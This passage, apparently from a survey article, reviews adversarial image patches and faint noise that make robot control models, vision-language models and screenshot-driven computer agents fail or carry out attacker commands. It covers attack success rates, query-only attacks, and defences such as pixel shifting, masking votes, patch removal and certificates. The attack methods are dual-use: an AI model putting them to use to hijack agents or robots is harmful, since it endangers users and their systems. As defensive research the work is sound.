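| Cosmos Policy | 1.5% | 14% | 61% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4% | 13% | 50% |
| π0 | 7% | 24% | 74% |

The figures are failure rates for whichever of two versions of the patch did better on average. Even a random patch under an object can disturb a robot, particularly FastWAM, but optimising the patch raised the failure rate by a further 30 to 55 percentage points.

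The patch's effect depended heavily on its placement. When Liu, Lin and colleagues moved it to three fixed spots on the table, unrelated to the task's objects, even the most effective spot caused failure rates of only 19% to 27% on four of the models and 50% on π0. In tasks with two objects, they put the patch under the second one. The robots failed in 293 of 300 attempts, and in 90% of these failures they had already handled the first object correctly. An attacker can therefore choose which part of a task to disrupt by moving the same patch.

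Printed copies of the patch also disrupted a real robot, according to Liu, Lin and colleagues, but their main text gives no failure rates. *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates for a small robot arm that had to put a banana in a bowl, with 50 attempts per condition. Lu, Jiang and colleagues optimised a patch covering about 6.5% of the input, using only a public vision encoder and six frames from demonstrations of one task. The patch raised the failure rate from 8% to 100% for FastWAM and from 20% to 80% for DreamWAM, a related model. However, the attack as defined in the paper replaces pixels in the camera image before the encoder processes it, so these trials show that a real robot can fail in this way, but not that a printed patch would have the same effect.

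Success rates for patches pasted into the image probably overstate what the same pattern can do as an object in the scene, and the difference may be large. In simulation, Lu, Jiang and colleagues pasted their patch into a fixed corner of the image, and FastWAM failed every LIBERO task, compared with 19% of attempts with a random patch. When Liu, Lin and colleagues adapted the same method to their sheet on the table, FastWAM failed 59% of the time, compared with 38% with a random sheet. On LaWAM, the adapted patch was barely better than random. The adaptation may not have suited the method, which could explain some of the drop.

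### What does a natural look cost?

*Hidden in Plain Sight*, published in August 2026, addresses this with an attack called DURA. DURA adds noise to an ordinary picture in the compressed representation of an image generator, which then removes the noise step by step. At each step, the attack pushes the result towards a patch that makes the robot perform a chosen action, such as standing still, and mixes in 20% of the path the generator would have followed without interference. The patch keeps recognisable content because the generator has learned what ordinary pictures look like.

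The table gives average failure rates for OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator. UADA and TMA are earlier attacks that optimise the pixels directly and produce patches that look like noise.

| Patch | Access | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.5% |
| Ordinary picture, not optimised | | 39.5% |
| UADA | White-box | 100% |
| TMA | White-box | 99.8% |
| DURA | White-box | 100% |
| TMA, adapted to queries | Robot's actions only | 42% |
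| DURA | Robot's actions only | 86% |

With white-box access, DURA's natural look did not measurably weaken the attack, but all three attacks caused failure rates at or near 100%, which left little room for a difference to show. DURA might still need a larger patch than the noise-like attacks to reach that rate. The failure rate it caused was 77% when the patch covered 2% of the image and 99% at 5%. Testing the noise-like patches at 2% would show whether they need less area, but the comparison of patch sizes covers only DURA.

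The natural patch did much better when the attacker had only query access. The generator restricts the search to plausible pictures, which probably makes a useful direction easier to find, much as reducing the number of free pixel values does. The search still took about 205,000 queries per patch, and each query returned the robot's numerical actions, which give the attacker more information than a VLM's written answer would.

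Liu, Chen and Hu also found little difference in a digital test on LLaVA-1.5. A patch that started as random noise succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 87% for one that started as a cat and 88% for one that started as a dog. On this evidence, an attacker loses little effectiveness by choosing a natural-looking patch, at least when it covers 5% of the image or more. Neither paper includes a survey of whether people would find the patches suspicious.

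The results that *Hidden in Plain Sight* labels "physical" also come from the simulator. The researchers made those patches with a model trained on real-world footage. OpenVLA failed 100% of the time with the white-box version and 79% of the time with the query version. In a separate demonstration, they held a printed patch in view of a real Franka robot arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm stopped, resumed when they removed the patch, and stopped again when they put it back. They report no success rate for this demonstration.

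### Patches inside screenshots

Some assistants operate a computer by taking screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. An attacker who controls one picture on the screen can use a mixed perturbation, which combines a mask with a cap on each pixel's change, as XSPA does. Faint changes are practical here because the picture isn't printed or photographed before it reaches the model.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked a Windows agent with "malicious image patches" that filled about a seventh of the screen, either as part of a desktop background or as a picture in a social media post. The agent was built on Llama 3.2 Vision, a family of open VLMs, and the attacker had the model's weights. A separate program, the screen parser, draws numbered boxes around buttons and links before the model receives the screenshot. The patch had to avoid those boxes, keep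 whole-number pixel values and survive resizing. An attack succeeded only if the model wrote a preset harmful program exactly.

A patch made for one screen and one request always worked with that screen and request. With new requests on the same screen, it worked between 57% and 100% of the time when the model always chose the most likely next word. The same patch never worked on new screens. Moving icons or changing the neighbouring posts was enough to make it fail.

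Training over twelve screens and twelve requests solved this problem. On unseen screens and requests, the new patches worked every time when the model output its most likely words, and 75% to 90% of the time when the output was sampled more randomly. Finding these patches took 20,000 to 28,000 steps instead of 600 to 3,000. With a different screen parser, success fell to between 40% and 98%, even when the model output its most likely words. A single patch trained on three versions of Llama worked on all three but failed on a fourth.

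Even on a screen, a faint patch can fail if the system compresses the image. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tested an attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on computer-using agents. After JPEG compression, the attack succeeded 23% of the time, or 41% when the attacker had prepared the image for compression.

Patches can also fail when they are moved. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a 700 × 500 pixel patch on web pages, which would fill about 17% of a 1920 × 1080 screen. Each pixel value could differ from a starting image by up to 32 levels. At the position used in training, the patch made the model write the attacker's command in 11 of 12 attempts. At eight other positions around it, the patch failed in all 96 attempts. The patch was trained for only one position, so this result does not show that patches trained over many positions would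 fail too.

Their main experiment also measured what the model wrote separately from what happened on the computer. It tested five open models, with a patch optimised on each, in 600 cases in total. The model wrote the attacker's command in 84.5% of cases, the agent's software recognised the intended action in 47%, and the computer's files, settings or services changed as the attacker wanted in 20%. UI-TARS-1.5 wrote the command every time, but the attack never took effect, whereas on Qwen3.5-4B it took effect in 56% of cases. A success rate based on text alone can therefore greatly overstate the harm to a working system.

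On shopping and booking sites, the attacker's picture appears among others whose order keeps changing. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that this reordering matters more on web pages than the rotations and distortions that affect printed patches. An agent may choose a product by writing the number of its box, and that number can belong to a different product the next time the page loads. An image trained to produce one fixed number may then make the agent click on a product other than the attacker's.

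WebMirage alters a single picture, such as a product photograph, within a fixed limit on each pixel's change. During the search, it moves the picture between the places where the site could show it, swaps the neighbouring products and updates the target number each time. It also concentrates on the part of the model's answer that determines the click. The attacker has the agent's weights and code while making the picture, but afterwards controls only the picture.

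Across 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test site, WebMirage made the browser carry out the intended action in 92% of attempts on average. By the same criterion, the best earlier attack succeeded in 17%. WebMirage also transferred to VLMs that Han, Li and colleagues had not used in the search. The patches of Aichberger and colleagues did not transfer to unseen VLMs, possibly because they were designed to force an exact output. Other attacks with that goal have also transferred poorly.

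## Which defences stop which perturbations?

In experiments, slight processing of the image spoils faint global noise, as long as the attacker is unaware of the defence. This is expected, because the noise depends on many tiny changes staying exactly where the attacker put them. Randomly blacking out pixels disables some patches, even though patches should survive rougher processing than faint noise. A defender can also look for a patch and cover it up, but removing one from a robot's camera image restores only part of the lost performance.

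### Moving the picture by three pixels

Shifting an attacked picture by a few pixels can undo the attack. Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) tested this in *SmoothShift*, moving the pixels pushed off one edge to the opposite edge. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 answered a question correctly again after a 3-pixel shift but not after a 14-pixel shift, which is the width of the cells its encoder cuts the picture into. Average scores on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, showed that most shifts weakened the attack considerably on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, but shifts of exactly one or two cell widths helped much less.

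The encoder's first step offers a likely explanation. It multiplies the pixel values in a cell by a fixed set of weights and adds up the products, using the same weights for every cell. The noise therefore adds

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

to each number in the token. The attacker chooses the changes so that these products add up instead of cancelling. A 14-pixel shift moves the noise from one whole cell into the next, where every change meets the same weight as before, so the sum stays the same. A 3-pixel shift pairs each change with a different weight. If the signs then match only by chance, most of the products cancel. A colour cell of 14 × 14 pixels has 588 values, so with weights of equal size the sum would typically shrink from 588 units to about √588, or 24. Neighbouring weights in a real encoder tend to be similar, so the actual loss is probably smaller.

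SmoothShift applies two randomly chosen operations to each picture. One averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which blurs fine noise but mostly keeps edges. The other shifts, rotates or rescales the picture. Chen and colleagues attacked 500 pictures per dataset with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They ran up to five attacks on each picture and kept the worst score. The table shows accuracy on TextVQA and on VQAv2, which asks general questions about photographs.

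| Model and test | Clean, no defence | Clean, SmoothShift | 4/255, no defence | 4/255, SmoothShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | 49% | 46% | 11% | 42% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | 76% | 76% | 30% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TextVQA | 71% | 67% | 4% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, VQAv2 | 80% | 79% | 15% | 74% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, TextVQA | 76% | 75% | 18% | 67% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, VQAv2 | 76% | 75% | 34% | 72% |

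The defence moves and smooths the picture, which recovers most of the lost accuracy without any extra runs of the model. It lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures by up to 4 points, mainly on TextVQA, where fine detail matters. Moving the picture helped more than smoothing it. At 4/255, LLaVA-1.5 scored 40% on TextVQA with movement alone, 29% with smoothing alone and 42% with both.

This kind of processing is less effective against stronger noise. LLaVA-1.5's defended accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 70% at 4/255 to 61% at 16/255 and 47% at 32/255. An attacker who expects the processing can therefore regain some effect by making the noise more visible.

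In all these tests, the attacker prepared the noise for the undefended model. Chen and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows the defence, computes gradients through its operations and averages them over many random settings. This attacker partly overcame SmoothShift, and averaging over more settings generally lowered accuracy further, but accuracy stayed above that of the undefended model. Choosing the settings at random helps the defender because noise prepared for one shift works best when the defender uses that same shift.

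Chen and colleagues tested only global noise. A small shift might also disable a patch tuned to a single cell, as Gu, Tresp and Qin found with older classifiers, but it would do little against a patch that works in many positions.

### Random noise and compression

Bailey and colleagues tested two simple defences on the images that made LLaVA output an exact string. They either added a random amount to every pixel value or compressed the image as a JPEG at various qualities. Moving patches held up best against both and kept working at high levels of noise and compression. Global perturbations withstood the added noise better when ε was larger.

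These results fit the expected contrast, but they don't prove that patches are inherently sturdier. The moving patches that worked on LLaVA were very large, and they had already been trained to work in many positions. Random noise and compression also leave their recognisable text and objects largely intact. Their size and training may explain their sturdiness better than the fact that they are patches.

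Bailey and colleagues used only a small set of prompts and call their investigation preliminary. They trained none of the images to evade the defences, so an attacker who prepares for compression could probably do better, as happened with the global noise used against computer-using agents.

### Blacking out pixels and taking a vote

Blacking out part of a patch can make it fail. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 300 patches that made LLaVA-1.5 produce harmful content. Some were optimised to make the encoder's output resemble its output for a harmful picture, and the others to make the model produce harmful text directly. When they blacked out enough randomly chosen pixels inside a patch, its success rate dropped to about 5%.

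A defender doesn't know where the patch is, so their defence, SmoothVLM, spreads the blacked-out pixels over the whole picture:

1. Make several copies of the picture and black out a different random 5% to 20% of the pixels in each.
2. Have the VLM answer every copy.
3. Have a separate language model judge whether each answer fulfils the attacker's goal.
4. Take the majority verdict, and return one of the answers that agree with it.

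With ten copies, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on both LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and 67% to 95% of the answers recovered the content of the original picture, depending on the settings. Ten copies took less than a minute, which is fast compared with the half hour it takes to make a patch but slow for a chat assistant. Both models date from before 2025.

The vote magnifies whatever advantage the random masking gives. If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of the N copies do so is

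Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. For ten copies, this gives 99% when α is 0.8 and 83% when α is 0.6. When α is only 0.4, the vote lowers the chance to 37%. The defence therefore needs a level of masking at which most copies already defeat the attack.

Sun and colleagues call SmoothVLM certifiable, but its formula is only as reliable as α. They assume that blacking out a certain share of a patch almost always disables it, and support this with results from their 300 patches rather than a proof. The assumption might not hold for a new kind of patch. The method also has a practical gap, because the judge, as defined, compares each answer with the attacker's target text, which a real defender would not have.

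Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the defence by optimising patches over random masks. Success rates were extremely low, and after 8,000 steps, or about 50 minutes on one GPU, the search had still not reached the required level. They argue that a thorough search would take at least ten times as long as an ordinary attack. That would discourage an attacker who needs a new patch for every picture, but perhaps not one who wants to reuse a single patch.

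SmoothVLM was designed for patches because earlier work had already used diffusion models, which can regenerate a picture without its noise, against global perturbations. According to the limitations section of its paper, SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to global attacks. Blacking out a tenth of the pixels leaves nine tenths of the noise in place and aligned with the encoder's cells, whereas shifting the image by 3 pixels misaligns all of it.

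### Finding a patch and removing it

When a patch captures a model's attention, that attention may reveal where the patch is. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to protect robots without retraining their models. The defence looks for image regions that hold the model's attention over time, and discounts attention explained by the known position of the robot's arm. It then tries nine ways of treating each suspicious region, such as filling it with grey, blurring it or painting over it to match its surroundings. It favours the treatment that most reduces attention to the region and makes the model more certain of its next action. It keeps that treatment for up to 20 steps, then checks again.

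The table shows how often OpenVLA completed its tasks in the LIBERO simulator.

| Camera image | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69% | 67.5% |
| Plain grey square | 68% | 59% |
| UADA patch | 0% | 53% |
| Patch of Xu and colleagues | 3% | 54% |
| UPA, which misdirects the arm | 9% | 38% |
| RFAS, made to transfer between models | 0% | 55% |

In the grey-square row, OpenVLA succeeded 68% of the time without a defence when a grey square replaced the patch. This is a useful upper limit, since it suggests that a perfect replacement of the patch would restore almost all of the lost performance. RECLAIM falls about 15 points short of this limit on UADA, partly because it often treats the wrong area. The treated region and the true patch overlapped by only 51% of their combined area. On a second robot model, NORA, UADA was a weaker attack, and RECLAIM raised success only from 37%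 to 40%.

Removal also has drawbacks when there is nothing to remove. On long tasks, RECLAIM lowered success on clean images from 50% to 30%. That difference is only four attempts out of twenty, but success on long tasks also fell by 25 points when the image contained a harmless square. Decisions took twice as long on average, at 549 milliseconds, and the full check, run every 20 steps, took almost six seconds. An older removal method, PAD, was slower overall and restored success to only 41% under UADA.

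Zhu and colleagues used patches made in advance, so their results don't cover an attacker who knows the defence. Such an attacker could penalise attention to the patch during the search. The patch might then do less damage, but Xu and colleagues found that even random noise in a patch can disrupt OpenVLA without attracting its attention.

Detecting a patch seems easier than repairing the damage. Horiba and colleagues detected most patched steps but could undo little of the harm. Suppressing the feature linked to the patch all the time, instead of only after a detection, reduced π0.5's success on clean images from 54% to 35%. They left attacks new to the detector for future work.

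### A certificate for patches of limited size

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within stated limits can change the result by more than a stated amount. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, provide one for robots, building on the masking idea of *PatchCleanser*. They don't need to find the patch. Instead, they prepare a set of overlapping square masks, such that at least one mask completely hides any patch up to P pixels wide. With masks M pixels wide, placed s pixels apart, this works as long as

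P ≤ M − s + 1

For example, masks 75 pixels wide and 38 pixels apart are enough for a patch 38 pixels wide. For each decision, the defence applies one mask and has the model choose an action. It keeps that mask in place, adds each mask in the set in turn, and has the model choose again each time. If all the new choices are close enough to the first, the robot carries out the first choice and the decision counts as certified. Otherwise the defence starts again with a different mask. If no mask passes, the robot acts without a certificate.

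The proof works because one of the second masks must cover the patch, wherever it is, and with that mask in place the picture is the same as if the patch had never been there. A certified action is therefore close to an action that the model would choose with the patch hidden. This holds whatever pixels the patch contains, so an attacker gains nothing from knowing the defence as long as the patch stays within the size limit.

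The certificate covers the consistency of the robot's actions rather than the success of its task. Success follows only if every sequence of actions within the tolerance completes the task, which Lu, Peng and colleagues state as an extra condition. They tested the defence in LIBERO against existing patch attacks:

| Robot model | Success under attack | Success with every decision certified |
|---|---|---|
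| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94% | 94% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 62% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 76.5% |

In simulation, the defence seems to reduce ordinary performance only slightly. Xu and colleagues measured success rates of 97% for OpenVLA-OFT and 85% for π0 with no attack or defence. These are only a few points above the defended rates in the table, though the comparison is rough because the test settings differ. Results were less encouraging on a real robot arm with π0.5. In ten attempts per condition, the robot succeeded nine times without the patch, four times with it, and six times with the patch and the defence. Only three of those six successes had a full certificate.

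Another drawback is that Lu, Peng and colleagues set the tolerance so that up to half of all unattacked episodes may go without a certificate. They could certify more episodes by accepting larger differences between actions, but each certificate would then guarantee less. The defence also needs many runs of the model. With the 8 × 8 grid of masks used in one series of tests, the published procedure takes at least 66 runs per decision and could in principle take more than 4,000.

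Another series of tests used a certified patch width of 38 pixels. A square of that width covers about 3% of a 224 × 224 image. The guarantee would not cover the 50 × 50 patches common in attacks on OpenVLA. Larger patches can be certified, but this lowered both success and certification rates in testing. The guarantee also doesn't cover two patches that are far apart, or global noise, which only a mask over the whole image could hide.

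### Why a certificate for small changes doesn't cover a patch

Another family of certificates limits the ℓ2 distance instead of the area. In Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, the defender adds strong random noise to many copies of an image, has LLaVA-1.6 answer a harmful request with each copy, and has another language model judge the answers. Suppose the answers are harmless with probability p, where p is more than half. The majority verdict then cannot change as long as the attacker's change to the image has an ℓ2 distance below

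R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A probability of 0.84 gives about 1, and 0.999 gives about 3.1.

Seferis and colleagues set σ to 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and used up to 10,000 copies. Even if every one of 10,000 answers is harmless, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 0.9993. The largest possible radius is therefore

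R ≈ 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6

The 60 × 60 patch in the earlier worked example had an ℓ2 distance of 31.2, about twenty times this radius. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of √3, or about 1.73, so the certificate does not cover even that one-pixel patch. A patch outside the radius may still fail, but the certificate does not guarantee that it will.

Faint global noise hardly fits inside the radius either. An ℓ2 distance of 1.6, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, changes each pixel value by only about one level. The white-box attacks on LLaVA worked at 4 levels, and noise of 8 levels has an ℓ2 distance of 12.2. Within its narrow limits, however, the guarantee applies to every attacker, including one who knows the defence.

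The noise severely degrades the image, since a standard deviation of 0.5 is about 128 of the 255 pixel levels. A model can still refuse a harmful request that comes with such an image, but it could hardly describe the picture accurately. The defence can also work with fewer copies. With 100 copies, Seferis and colleagues got about half the radius that 10,000 copies gave, in 2.8 seconds on four GPUs.

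### Adversarially trained encoders

Developers can also change the model instead of the picture. In adversarial training, they make new perturbations against the current encoder at each step and train it to resist them. FARE trains the encoder to give an attacked picture nearly the same embedding as the clean one, while TeCoA trains it to match the attacked picture with the right caption. Either encoder can then replace the ordinary CLIP encoder in a VLM.

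These encoders reduce the damage from faint noise but do not prevent it. In one test in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), which compared several of them inside multimodal models, noise at 4/255 lowered the score from 75 to 28 with ordinary CLIP, from 67 to 41 with FARE, and from 72 to 58 with AdvXLCLIP-L, the best adversarially trained encoder tested. Protection also weakens quickly when the noise exceeds the level used in training. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), FARE's image classification accuracy dropped from 71% on clean pictures to 45% at 2/255 and 19% at 4/255, a strength it had not been trained on.

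Models made robust to noise often do worse on unaltered pictures. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a robust version of LLaVA scored 25% on clean TextVQA pictures, about half the standard model's score. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust CLIP did worse than plain CLIP in most tests of natural variation, such as unusual but unaltered pictures. Longer training may reduce this loss. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) attributes large drops on clean pictures to short adversarial tuning of a pretrained CLIP model, and instead trains CLIP on adversarial images from the start.

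Training on faint noise gives little reason to expect protection against patches, because the encoder learns to ignore changes of a few levels spread over the picture, whereas a patch can change the pixels it covers by 100 levels or more. Xu and colleagues therefore trained OpenVLA's encoder on patches. They kept updating the patch during training and regularly restarted it from random noise, so that the encoder would not learn to resist only one pattern. The table gives average failure rates in LIBERO with a 50 × 50 pixel patch.

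| Condition | Original encoder | Encoder trained on patches |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25% | 27% |
| Random noise patch | 47% | 27% |
| Xu and colleagues' patch | 100% | 66% |
| UPA patch | 97% | 61% |
| UADA patch | 97% | 78% |

The training eliminated the effect of random patches and lowered scores on clean images by less than two points. Optimised patches still caused most attempts to fail, and the training gave almost no protection on harder tasks. On the long tasks, Xu and colleagues' own patch caused failure 91% of the time, and UADA 97%.

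To test a robust encoder against an attacker who knows about the defence, researchers can attack that encoder directly. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for LLaVA, generating new noise for each version of the model, but limits the noise to 2/255. It is unclear whether Xu and colleagues made new patches for the retrained encoder or reused patches made for the original. If they reused them, the remaining failure rates are probably underestimates.

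### Attackers who adapt

Most defences that process the input are tested under easier conditions than retrained encoders. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes the standard procedure for CLIP, in which researchers make the noise against the undefended model and add the defence only afterwards. The paper argues that this is realistic because attackers can download the public model without knowing what a company has built around it. That may hold for a first attack, but an attacker who can send repeated queries could notice the defence and adjust.

 

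*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) warns that existing defences of this kind remain vulnerable to attacks designed to circumvent them. In *ATAC* (2025), a CLIP defence kept some of its robustness against such attacks. Gradient Token Masking worked about equally well on global noise and fixed patches, but it also lost part of its protection once attackers planned for it.

To adapt to these defences, an attacker using global noise has to make it work under many random shifts and filters. This takes more computation and may require a larger ε, which makes the noise more visible. An attacker using a patch against a size-limited certificate only has to enlarge the patch or add another one, but this makes the attack easier to notice.
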